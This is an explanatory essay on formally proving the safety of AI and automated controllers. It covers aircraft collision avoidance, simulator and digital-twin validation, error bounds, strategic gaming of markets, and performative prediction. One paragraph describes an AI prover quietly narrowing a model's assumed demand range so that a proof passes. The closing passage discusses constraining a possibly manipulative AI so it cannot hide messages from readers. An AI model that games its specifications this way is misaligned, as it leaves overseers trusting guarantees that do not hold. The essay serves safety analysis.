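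The assumptions about people matter as much as the geometry. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A proof that assumes the pilot follows the collision-avoidance system does not cover that case. Cleaveland and colleagues dropped the assumption that the intruder flies in a straight line by treating the encounter as a game in which it may change speed and direction within limits. They proved that a pilot in the safe regions always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The regions depend on those limits, so somebody still has to find out how sharply real intruders manoeuvre.

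Later work applied similar methods to neural networks that could replace the table. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) showed that such networks could be safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain limits, but found potentially unsafe encounters when those limits were relaxed. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) proved two collision-avoidance networks safe in about 20 minutes each. It also found unsafe instructions, including one that told a pilot who was already climbing to descend steeply. Another network in the paper, which steered an airship, did very well on average, but the analysis found what ordinary testing had not: the network was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle some unlikely gusts.

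### What AI provers have changed

The effort of finding proofs used to be a strong objection to the approach because, as Ammann notes in the second version of ARIA's thesis, it has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. By late 2026 the objection is much weaker. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

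A small program can check the 17 million lines of the proof, so nobody has to read them. Dalrymple's plan for safety proofs also relied on AI systems to find proofs and a small program to check them. In 2024 it was doubtful that they could find proofs hard enough to justify the effort, but AI systems clearly can now, at least in pure mathematics.

Progress on certificates for physical systems has been less dramatic. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to train a neural network to satisfy the barrier conditions at sample states and then verify that it satisfies them everywhere. Checking such a certificate doesn't always take much less computation than finding it, although Ammann expects it to. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods rely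 on general-purpose logic solvers, whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods also assume full knowledge of the system, an assumption that an assessor has to question.

Language models may avoid part of this work by proposing formulas instead of networks. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* trained a language model to write barrier certificates, and the model succeeded more often and more efficiently than earlier numerical and neural methods. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to write certificates, and logic solvers and Lean to check them. Updating proofs may also get easier. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) develops a way to carry a safety proof from one version of a model to another, which the ACAS X team had to do by hand.

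The lack of a proof is now much weaker evidence against a domain than it was in 2024. A team that gave up on a proof then should try again with current tools before it rejects the domain. Better provers can't prove a false statement, so they can't help if the controller is unsafe in the model, or if the model is so broad that no controller could be safe in it. They also don't make undecidable problems decidable, though they may find the structure that makes a particular large problem easy.

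Better provers also bring a new risk. When a proof fails, the easiest repair is often to narrow the range of values the model assumes. An AI system that drafts both the model and the proof may find that the proof succeeds if maximum demand is set at 90 m³ an hour, although the town sometimes uses 100. The checker will accept the proof because it is correct for that model. Ammann expects that, as proof search improves, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

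The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about numbers, so no measurement can make it false, but a safety guarantee for ACAS X depends on facts that must be measured. A modern prover might well extend the 2015 result to the gaps between the grid points, or to aircraft that turn. It could not establish how quickly tired pilots respond to an alarm, which takes flight records and simulator trials.

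## Checking what a simulator or digital twin is evidence for

Trials with tired pilots in a flight simulator are useful only if the simulator is enough like a real cockpit. Many industries already have simulators of their equipment, and some have digital twins, which are simulations of a particular real system, updated with data from it. An assessor has to find out how such a simulator can be used in a proof and what evidence there is that it matches the real system, even though the team that has it may think the modelling is done.

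### Simulators, formal models and digital twins

A simulator takes a starting state and some inputs and calculates one course of events. Suppose the water company has a simulator of its tank that draws each hour's demand at random from old meter records. Its engineers simulate a million days, and the volume always stays between 200 and 900 m³. Even with demand rounded to the nearest cubic metre, a day has about 7 × 10⁴² possible sequences of demand, so the runs cover almost none of them. The runs also can't include a big fire if the records contain none.

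A formal model defines mathematically which states can follow any given state, so a verifier can use it in a proof that covers all of them together, as the two-case proof for the tank did. The simulator may contain the same balance equation, but its code also contains random-number generators, rounding and perhaps a commercial library that only the supplier can read. A verifier can't use that code until someone describes everything the code can do.

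*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a report by a US National Academies committee, defines a digital twin strictly. Data from the real system must update the model, and the model's predictions must inform decisions about the real system. Others use the term more loosely. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, note that the term has no agreed definition and that some twins are only dashboards that display live readings. The National Academies committee also heard repeatedly that the publicity around digital twins outweighs the evidence of success.

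Updating a twin with live data can make it more accurate but also make an earlier proof about it obsolete. If wear reduces the capacity of the tank's pump from 120 to 100 m³ an hour, the twin's estimate soon falls to 100 as well, and its forecasts stay as accurate as before. But the proof assumed that the pump could deliver more than the greatest outflow, which is 105 m³ an hour, so the guarantee no longer holds. The company has to repeat the proof after each update, or prove the result in advance for a range of pump capacities.

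The National Academies use "verification" to mean checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and "validation" to mean checking how well the model represents the real world for its intended uses. A supplier can therefore truthfully claim to have verified a simulator even if nobody has proved anything about safety.

### What a verifier needs from a simulator

To turn a simulator into a sound over-approximation, a team needs:

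- a list of every input and random draw in the code, with a set that contains all the possible values of each
- a limit on how far rounding and other numerical errors can move the result
- a set that contains every state the real system can start in, including quantities the simulator leaves out
- a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the simulator, under all the conditions in which the controller will rely on it.

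The limit on deviation is usually the hardest to get, because nobody can find it by reading the code. It has to come from validation.

### Validation for a stated use

Mertens and Denil analyse a standard definition of validation and conclude that a model is valid only for a stated purpose, under stated conditions and to a stated accuracy, so a new purpose requires new validation. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024), a paper on automated driving, similarly holds that a model can be "sufficiently valid" for an application but never absolutely valid.

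Suppose the water company has another simulator that forecasts the town's outflow for the next hour, with forecasts ranging from 45 to 95 m³. Over 1,000 hours, the forecast was wrong by 1 m³ in 999 of them and by 50 m³ in the other. The root-mean-square error, a common measure of average error, is 1.9 m³, which is excellent for estimating next month's electricity bill. But a safety proof requires the outflow to stay below the pump's 120 m³. When the forecast is 95 m³, the proof can tolerate only an error of less than 25 m³, so the single 50 m³ error matters more than the 999 small ones.

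The team should then test the simulator on data it did not use for fitting. Holding back a whole winter is better than holding back random hours, which is a weak test because demand at three o'clock resembles demand at two and four. If the team adjusts the simulator every time it does badly on that winter, the winter gradually becomes fitting data too, and the team needs to hold back another. With a digital twin, the team has to score each forecast before it updates the twin with the result.

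Pooling the held-back hours can hide a serious error. Suppose the real outflow is 50 m³ an hour for twelve hours at night and 90 for twelve hours by day, and a simulator swaps the two values. It still produces each value half the time, so it passes any test that compares only the overall distributions. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) calls such tests marginal and proposes conditional validation, which compares the simulator with the real system given what has happened in particular parts of the system. This also helps to identify which input model causes a mismatch.

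The simulator's estimates of its own uncertainty need testing as well. If it gives a 95% range for each of 200 held-back hours, about 10 of the real outflows should fall outside their ranges. If 30 do, the ranges are too narrow. But passing this test does not justify claims about much rarer errors. An analyst who fits a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.9 m³ to the forecast errors will calculate that the probability of a 12 m³ error is less than one in a billion. That figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve and is inconsistent with the records, which include an error of 50 m³ in only 1,000 hours.

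### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks whether the real system ever does something that the model rules out. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) point out that ordinary fitting minimises the average error, so it doesn't limit how far the real system can deviate from the model. Their method adds unknown terms to the existing model, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose sets of values for those terms that cover every recorded run while keeping the model's reachable sets small.

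For the outflow simulator, one unknown term with a range of ±50 m³ is enough to cover all 1,000 hours. The outflow could then reach 145 m³, which is more than the pump delivers, so the proof fails. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) describes the same trade-off between keeping a model simple and limiting the nondeterminism it needs.

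It is better to find out what happened during the bad hour than to delete it as an outlier. Deleting it would make the proof succeed, which is a good reason to be suspicious of anyone who does so. If a crew was flushing a water main, the modeller can add flushing to the model as a separate input, with limits on its size and duration. The range for the remaining error then shrinks to ±1 m³.

There are several kinds of conformance, and they justify different conclusions:

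- **Reachset conformance:** at each time step, the model's reachable set contains every output that the real system can produce. This is enough for a limit that applies at each moment, such as 200 to 900 m³.
- **Trace conformance:** the model can reproduce every complete sequence of outputs. Specifications about the order of events need this, for example that an alarm follows a low reading within an hour.
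- **Simulation conformance:** the model can reproduce the internal states along with the outputs. Specifications about internal states need this, and testing it requires measurements of the state.

The difference between reachset and trace conformance can matter a lot. Suppose a gauge reads either 5 m³ too high throughout a run or 5 m³ too low throughout, but in a bad model of the gauge, the error changes sign at every reading. The error at any single reading can be +5 or −5 m³ in both the model and the real gauge, so the model is reachset-conformant. However, averaging two consecutive readings removes the error in the model but not in the real gauge, so a proof that relied on averaging would not hold for the real gauge. A test of trace conformance would expose the fault, because the model cannot produce the same error twice in a row.

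*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that a team with a finite number of samples can check conformance for those samples but can't prove it in general. Also, if the verification software computes tighter reachable sets than the tool that established conformance, the safety result may not carry over to the real system.

The samples do support a statistical claim. If the 1,000 hours are independent and future conditions are the same, the team can be 95% confident that at most about 3 in 1,000 future hours will fall outside the fitted range. That still allows about 26 such hours a year. Fitting more terms to the same data generally weakens the claim.

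Conformance is also useful for systems with many parts. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that reachset conformance still holds when engineers connect parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. With five parts and four versions of each, a team can analyse 20 parts instead of 1,024 complete systems. On a test bench for car brakes, they also built a conservative model of a hydraulic unit from its inputs and outputs alone, so the method may also help teams that have to include a supplier's sealed component. The chances of error still add up, so if each of five parts has a 1% chance of leaving its predicted set, there may be a 5% chance that at least one does.

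### The conditions that the evidence covers

A validity frame records the range over which a model is valid, the outside factors that can affect it, and the procedures for comparing it with the real system. *Real-Time Adaptive Abstraction and Approximation Using Validity Frames* (2023) traces the idea to the "experimental frames" of the 1980s. For the outflow simulator, the frame might specify forecasts accurate to 25 m³, at temperatures from −5 to 30 °C, with no fire or flushing in progress, for the pipe network as it stood in March. A runtime monitor could check each of these assumptions.

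Records from normal operation often cover too few conditions. Mertens and Denil explain that an operator can rarely experiment on a system in use, so the data come only from the conditions the system meets. This is a particular problem for safety because competent operators avoid dangerous conditions. If they have never let the tank fall below 280 m³, ten years of records contain no evidence about how the gauge behaves at 210 m³. An AI controller that saves electricity by keeping the tank low may spend much of its time around that level. The company could fill this gap by draining the tank to 210 m³ one night, but nobody can black out a city to test a model of its power grid. Inverter models used for grids have already failed in practice.

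Validity frames also go out of date, since equipment wears out and people repair or misuse it. Mertens and Denil tried continuous validation on a gantry crane of the kind found in ports. They compared the twin with measurements to detect changes, then used past data to correct the twin's parameters. The National Academies also call for continual validation. They consider methods for judging a model's accuracy mature for some single components, but less so for empirical models and for systems that combine several kinds of physics. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of research that uses digital twins to develop AI systems, found little attention to whether results carry over from simulation to reality, and recommended validity frames.

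### What researchers assume about their models

The survey of cyber-physical systems by Li and colleagues gives some idea of which assumptions published guarantees depend on. They used a fixed set of search terms and chose 43 papers on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance. They left out papers that had no obvious guarantee or were too similar to ones they already had. The sample is therefore not random, and they think it probably over-represents modelling and verification. Each of the survey's 423 assumptions could have several labels, and there were 637 labels in total.

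| Kind of assumption | Share of labels | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The model's mathematical form, its accuracy, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The environment, human behaviour, faults, tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physical dynamics, starting states, limits on actions, timing |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception |

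Most modelling labels concern the mathematical form that makes the analysis possible. Only 14.3% of all labels concern model validity, or how closely the model matches the real system over the stated conditions. Another 10.0% concern tools and prior information that researchers take as given, including black-box simulators. Li and colleagues warn that a guarantee can fail because such a tool doesn't match the conditions of use, even when the model of the dynamics is accurate.

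The survey recommends that researchers state and test their assumptions about sensing and perception, and show how the result changes when those assumptions are relaxed. It did not count how often researchers tested their assumptions, so readers cannot infer from it what share of published guarantees would hold on real equipment.

*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) describes a small drone that was supposed to stay at least 200 mm from a wall. It kept hitting the wall, although the researchers observed no programming fault. In one incident, the drone's positioning system reported a distance of 210 mm when the true distance was 190 mm. The designers had assumed accurate positioning in both the software and the simulation, so more runs of the same simulation would not have revealed the problem. If the designers could prove that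 the error never exceeds 20 mm, keeping the reported distance at 220 mm or more would ensure that the drone stays at least 200 mm from the wall.

### How small the chance of error has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for carrying doubt about the model into the guarantee. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most ε, whatever has happened before. The chance that it is right at the first step is then at least 1 − ε, the chance that it is right at the first two is at least (1 − ε)², and so on. A proof that covers n steps therefore supports a probability of at least

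(1 − ε)ⁿ

that the real system meets the specification.

If a controller makes one decision every 4 seconds, it makes 7,884,000 a year. With ε at one in a million, the bound for a year is about e^(−7.884), or 0.0004. The proof therefore provides almost no assurance over a year, even though the model is right at 999,999 steps in a million. Raising the bound to 99% requires an ε of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. A low bound doesn't mean that an accident is almost certain, because the model can be wrong without causing harm.

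The rule of three can be used to estimate how much data that would take. If N independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/N, because a rate of 3/N would produce no failures only about 5% of the time, since (1 − 3/N)ᴺ is close to e⁻³. For a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹, N is about 2.4 billion steps, or roughly 300 years of operation without a failure. Showing from records alone that the chance of failure is at most 1% a year takes about 300 years without a failure regardless of the length of the step, even if the controller acts only once an hour.

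The same rule applies to an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which a self-driving car covers a million miles without intervention. They conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. "Probably" means 63% confidence in this case, and 95% confidence would take three million miles without intervention. A company with 300 similar cars can collect such data quickly, provided their failures are independent, but a country may have only one national grid to collect data from.

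Li and colleagues recommend stating two separate probabilities in a guarantee of this kind:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs [guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here α is the tolerated chance of failure in operation, and δ is the chance that the data were misleading. In the conformance test on 1,000 hours, α was 0.003 and δ was 0.05. If a claim of "99.7% safe" omits δ, readers can't tell how much evidence supports it.

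Real errors also tend to come in clusters. Suppose a model is wrong only during a kind of storm that comes about once in ten years, and then for 79 steps in a row, or just over five minutes. The average error rate is still one in a million, but the chance of a year without any error is about 0.9, far better than the 0.0004 for independent errors. But the records become much less informative, because there is about a one-in-three chance that ten years pass without such a storm. A team that treated those 79 million error-free steps as independent would conclude that ε was below 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 26 times too low.

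### What structural knowledge has to supply

Since nobody can wait 300 years, most of the support for a small ε has to come from knowing how the system works. A physical limit, such as the most water a pipe can carry, is especially valuable because it replaces millions of separate risks with one. The limit could still be wrong, for example because somebody measured the wrong pipe, but one inspection reduces that risk for every step at once. Physical laws are also already supported by outside evidence, so the water company doesn't need to establish conservation of mass from its own records.

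Redundancy can also help, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply, as they did for the tank's three gauges. Two independent safeguards need a failure rate of only about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per step each to reach 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ together. Less than four days of clean data could support that figure for each safeguard.

This avoids the 300 years only if the safeguards fail independently. Four days of data can't show that two safeguards never fail together. The gauges, for example, would fail together if they shared a power supply and it failed. A wiring diagram showing separate supplies, together with an analysis of what else the safeguards have in common, is much better evidence.

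### Whether the problem has only moved

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objected that a world model hasn't solved the safety problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on threat modelling, by listing their concerns and asking why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

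Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson gave the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 after engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults. The check did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson cited figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Dickson expected formal methods to provide, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of real behaviour over short periods.

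Dalrymple and colleagues reply partly with the formula containing ε, and add that regulators and the public can challenge explicit assumptions. Ammann defends the framework by relying on sound over-approximation, and doubts that other approaches to AI safety need fewer or less contentious assumptions.

Dickson is right about symbols, and the replies don't really dispute this. The value of ε is an estimate, so any operational guarantee that depends on it is also an estimate. The formula doesn't help a team that can't justify its ε, and it is hard to assign a probability to a mistake nobody has thought of. But a proof can be useful without establishing what happens in the world. The analysis of ACAS X found faulty instructions, which the designers then began to correct, even though it could not establish how real pilots behave.

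Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof moves the problem to its assumptions, but the problem can become much smaller. Before the proof, the water company had to consider every possible sequence of demand for as long as the tank was in use. Now it has to check a few limits on the pump, the demand, the leakage and the gauge, and it can investigate each with instruments and drawings. For a chatbot, the problem would not shrink, because predicting readers' reactions is at least as hard as the original question. The value of a proof therefore depends on whether its assumptions are easier to test than the safety claim. Threat modelling also requires such tests, because its conclusions rest on beliefs about the world too, and a proof requires threat modelling to decide what the model should include.

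Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof, since a manufacturer might have changed a circuit or left a back door. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that this requires trustworthy hardware. Dickson thought that only intensive and continuous physical inspection would be enough. A water company can inspect its own pump and pipes during ordinary maintenance, but a customer who uses an AI system over the internet cannot inspect the hardware it runs on.

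## Checking how much depends on strategic behaviour

The proof for the water tank assumes that the townspeople draw between 40 and 100 m³ an hour, whatever their reasons. This is fine as long as their water use doesn't depend on the controller. If they start to react to it, or try to fool it, old meter readings may no longer predict how much they will draw.

A domain can contain a lot of strategic behaviour and still be suitable for formal guarantees. Hackers attack verified software constantly, yet some of the best existing guarantees are about software. An assessor therefore has to ask what people could do to the controller, as well as how many of them have a reason to try.

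### Background, response and attack

A household can affect the water company's controller in three ways. A bath at seven is background variation, because the controller does not influence it. If the company makes water cheaper while the pump is running and the family moves its laundry to those hours, the family is responding to the pricing rule. If the family puts a magnet on its meter so that the company underestimates demand, it is attacking the controller.

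A useful test is whether the behaviour would change if the company published the controller's rule in full. The idea goes back to the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can. The bath would happen anyway, so it counts as background. The laundry and the magnet both depend on the rule. To tell them apart, the assessor can ask whether the family would still gain if the company knew exactly what the family was doing. It would still save money on the laundry, but the magnet would be useless.

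Keeping the rule secret gives little protection, because people learn by watching. Human drivers can notice that autonomous cars always give way without seeing the braking software. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around these cars once they are used to them. A million safe miles in the first year would then be weak evidence of safety in the third.

### Why old records may not help

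An assessor might hope to deal with responses by fitting a model to years of data on how people behave. The economist Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained why this can fail. He considered models of the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's policy, e is a random shock and θ is a list of fitted numbers that describe how people behave. Economists compared policies by changing x and leaving θ alone. But people make decisions with an eye to the future, so θ depends on what they expect the government to do, and a new policy can change it.

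One of his examples, slightly simplified, concerns spending. Suppose people spend 90% of the income they expect to last and save any windfall. A straight line fitted to records of income and spending then has a slope of

0.9 × P / (P + W),

where P is the variance of lasting income and W is the variance of windfalls. If P is three times W, the slope is 0.675, and a forecaster will predict that people spend about 68p of each extra pound. Now the government starts to send out one-off payments at random, which makes W five times as large as before. The slope falls to 0.34, although nobody has become any thriftier.

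Lucas accepted that the models of his day made good short-term forecasts. He argued that this success was no evidence about new policies, because it came from a period when the old policy was in force. Held-back data have the same weakness, since the winter the water company set aside for testing also came before the new controller. Econometricians disagree about how often the problem is serious, and some have found little sign of it in real data. But we can't simply assume in a safety case that θ will stay the same.

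### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can alter the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then fill. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible for this reason. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that his conclusion was too strong. If the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both stay within fixed limits, at least one forecast will come true even when published.

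That doesn't mean anyone will find it. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data that the previous version has influenced. They called this situation performative prediction. Write D(θ) for the distribution of the data after the company deploys a model with parameters θ. The distribution has sensitivity ε if

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models, where W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. Two more numbers describe the loss function, which measures the model's errors. The loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ as the parameters change, and its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

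ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose the water company publishes a forecast θ of the next day's demand, in cubic metres an hour. The town would use 100 without a forecast, but people who read that demand will be high fill their baths in case the taps run dry, so they use 100 + sθ. The company takes each day's demand as its next forecast:

θ(t+1) = 100 + sθ(t).

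If the loss is half the squared error, then γ and β both equal 1. The sensitivity is s, so the theorem guarantees convergence when s is below 1. With s = 0.5 and a first forecast of 100, the next three forecasts are 150, 175 and 187.5. The gap to 200 halves every day, so the forecast converges to 200. With s = 1.2 and the same first forecast, the next three are 220, 364 and 537, and the forecasts keep growing.

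When the forecast settles at 200, it is exactly right and would pass any validation test. But the pump delivers only 120 m³ an hour, so a full tank would reach its lower limit in under nine hours. Convergence makes the forecast consistent with the behaviour it causes, but it does not make the system safe. Safety requires demand and leakage together to stay at or below 120 m³ an hour. With leakage at 5, this means 100/(1 − s) ≤ 115, so s can be at most about 0.13.

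A stable model can still be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where the sensitivity is between γ/(2β) and γ/β and retraining converges to the model that performs worst after deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data collected there are always consistent with the model that produced them.

The theorem also assumes that a small change in the rule causes only a small change in behaviour. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction relies on this kind of smoothness instead of modelling what people want. Thousands of households may well react smoothly as a group. But a single large trader may ignore a trick that loses a dollar and put everything into it once it gains a dollar, and no finite ε can bound that jump. The condition is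 therefore of very little use when people attack the rule, though it has some use when they only respond to it. If any of the assumptions fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge (*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, 2026).

The company would also have to estimate s from past reactions, and Lucas expected this kind of number to change. The outlet pipe's limit of 160 m³ an hour is more useful because it is the same for both values of s.

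### California's electricity market, 2000–01

*Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a report by the staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, investigates what happened after California opened a new electricity market in 1998. A power exchange auctioned the next day's electricity, and the grid operator, CAISO, bought any remaining shortfall in real time. For two years the market performed well and saved customers billions of dollars, so a model of it would probably have passed every test. Then hydropower from the north-west ran short, and exploiting the rules became very profitable.

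One of the largest distortions came from a buyer trying to save money. CAISO capped the price in its real-time market, so the utility PG&E, which had about 85% of the demand in northern California, bought less in the auction as the price there approached the cap. For the hour from noon on 26 August 2000, PG&E expected to need 9,060 MW. It offered to buy all of that at $75 or less, but only half at $200. The auction price was $249, so PG&E bought 3,813 MW and left about 58% of its demand for the real-time market. The designers had meant the real-time market to supply less than 5% of the electricity.

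Traders at Enron, an energy company, responded with a strategy they called "fat boy". Every company had to submit a schedule in which supply equalled demand. Enron had spare electricity to sell in real time, so it invented customers to match. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) found that Enron routinely overstated its demand by 500 to 1,000 MW in 2000. The spare electricity was real and helped to fill the gap that PG&E had left. Another company, Reliant, told investigators that CAISO had created an artificial customer for it so that its schedule would balance.

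Traders adjusted such strategies quickly. On 20 and 21 May 2000, the real-time price reached its cap of $750 while electricity in the auction cost $40–50. On 22 May, Enron and a Canadian company overstated their schedules by 1,000 to 2,000 MW. By 23 May, the real-time price had dropped to around $200 and the auction price had risen to $300–500, so the strategy was temporarily unprofitable. A model fitted to the prices of 21 May would have been out of date two days later.

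Other strategies were plain deception. CAISO paid companies to schedule electricity against the flow on a congested line, which was supposed to relieve the congestion. In "Death Star", Enron scheduled electricity in a loop that ended where it began. Its lawyers wrote, in a memo reported by CBS News, that Enron "gets paid for moving energy to relieve congestion without actually moving any energy". This worked because CAISO's software modelled electricity as following its scheduled path, when it often takes a different one. CAISO later searched its records for schedules that might have been loops and found payments of $14.4 million to about 20 companies, including $2.8 million to Enron. It could not tell how many of these schedules were genuine.

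Some of these schemes would have been easy to block. In May 1999 Enron scheduled 2,900 MW on a line that could carry only 15 MW. Checking the schedule against the line's limit would have caught this. In the summer of 2000 it earned $54,000 on three days by scheduling exports that relieved congestion on paper and then cancelling them. CAISO banned this on 21 July, and it stopped. But banning one trick doesn't stop the others. The Los Angeles Times' *Paper Trail Points to Roots of Energy Crisis* reports that the head of Los Angeles's power department recalled Enron's chief, Kenneth Lay, warning that whatever California did, he had "smart guys out there who can always figure out how to make money".

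The famous strategies did not cause the blackouts, however. The federal staff found no evidence that they had contributed, and *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* names a supply shortage and a badly flawed market design as the root causes of the crisis. CAISO also said the strategies did not cause the blackouts, and although it had an interest in saying so, its explanation is plausible. It ran the grid on measured demand and generation, and ignored the false schedules when it estimated how much electricity the state would need. Underscheduling by PG&E and others was more dangerous, because operators then had to find large amounts of electricity at the last minute.

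Meters and line ratings limit how much a false schedule can affect blackouts, so a specification about blackouts would have been fairly safe from invented customers. These limits would not have protected a specification about prices.

### Rationing games

Suppose a factory has 1,000 boxes and ten shops each need 120. The factory shares out the boxes in proportion to orders, so if every shop orders what it needs, each gets 100. If one shop orders 150 instead, it gets 122 and the others get just under 98. If they all order 150, each gets 100 again and has a reason to order even more. Orders can keep rising while customers buy no more than before.

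In 1997, Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described this as a rationing game, one of their four explanations for why orders often swing much more widely than sales. Their examples included computer memory chips in the 1980s, when fear of a shortage made orders rise much faster than use.

An AI system that plans production by treating orders as demand would produce too much. If every shop orders 300 boxes, the system plans for 3,000 when the shops need only 1,200. Once it has expanded production and the shortage ends, the shops cancel orders for the other 1,800. Each shop only wants to fill its shelves and need not wish the factory any harm, but it gains by misleading the factory, so its order is an attack by the test above.

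Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang recommended sharing out scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with cars. A shop can't raise last year's sales by placing a bigger order today. It might still raise this year's sales if it expects a shortage next year, but that costs money, unlike placing an order it can cancel.

The factory and CAISO's congestion software both mistakenly treated reported numbers as measurements. Nothing physical limits the number a person can type into a form, so a modeller who relies on such numbers needs either an independent check or a cost that makes lying unprofitable.

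### Covering everything people might do

Dalrymple and colleagues address this with nondeterminism, as in the model of the town's demand. Each person is assigned a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance. If the set is wide enough, the proof covers people who have read the rule, are trying to break it or are working together.

The price is caution. Let S(b) be the set of actions that are safe when people behave in way b. If B is the set of behaviours that the model allows, the actions that a verifier can approve are

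S(B) = the intersection of S(b) over all b in B.

Adding behaviours to B can remove actions from S(B) but never add any. S(B) can become empty even if there is a safe action for each behaviour taken separately. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if one knows which way the other will step, but without that knowledge, stepping to either side could cause a collision.

The company can choose how much demand the tank model allows. Suppose the company wants to switch off the pump for a five-hour service when the tank is full. The tank can lose 700 m³ before it reaches the lower limit, and leakage can take 5 m³ an hour.

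| Highest demand allowed (m³/hour) | Longest provable service | Can the pump keep up afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| 100, from meter records | 6.7 hours | Yes |
| 115 | 5.8 hours | Only just |
| 130 | 5.2 hours | No |
| 160, the most the pipe can carry | 4.2 hours | No |

Allowing for demand of 115 instead of 100 shortens the longest service by less than an hour. Allowing for slightly more than 115 has a more serious effect, because demand could then stay above what the pump supplies for as long as people liked, and no rule for the pump could keep the tank safe indefinitely. If the company allows for 160, it can't prove that the five-hour service is safe either, although on an ordinary day the service would leave the tank more than half full.

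Safety guarantees for traffic depend on assumptions about how drivers behave. Suppose two cars approach each other at 90 km/h each, with 2 metres between their paths. If one driver swerves as hard as the tyres allow, the car crosses that gap in about three-quarters of a second, during which the cars get 38 metres closer. A model that lets drivers do anything physically possible would therefore rule out driving on ordinary two-way roads. To prove anything useful, the modeller has to assume that drivers stay in their lanes. This assumption is fairly good, because a driver who swerves is likely to die too. Cutting in front of a cautious autonomous car is much less risky for the driver who does it, so an assumption that drivers won't do that deserves less trust.

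### The challenge about human psychology

The critic who asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology also asked for a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting that psychology. The critic strongly expected the approach to fail here, unless the proposal amounted to not building such systems or to limiting them to tasks with formally checkable answers. If the systems were limited in this way, the critic asked, what share of valuable work would be left?

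The easiest sound over-approximation is to assume that a person may do anything physically possible. The water company can use it and ignore psychology, because the pipe limits the effect of opening taps. For a chatbot, the verifier could approve only silence under this assumption.

Defenders of the framework, who don't propose it for chatbots, propose limiting the output of a very capable AI system that might manipulate its readers. The system would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only choose between giving that answer and refusing, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

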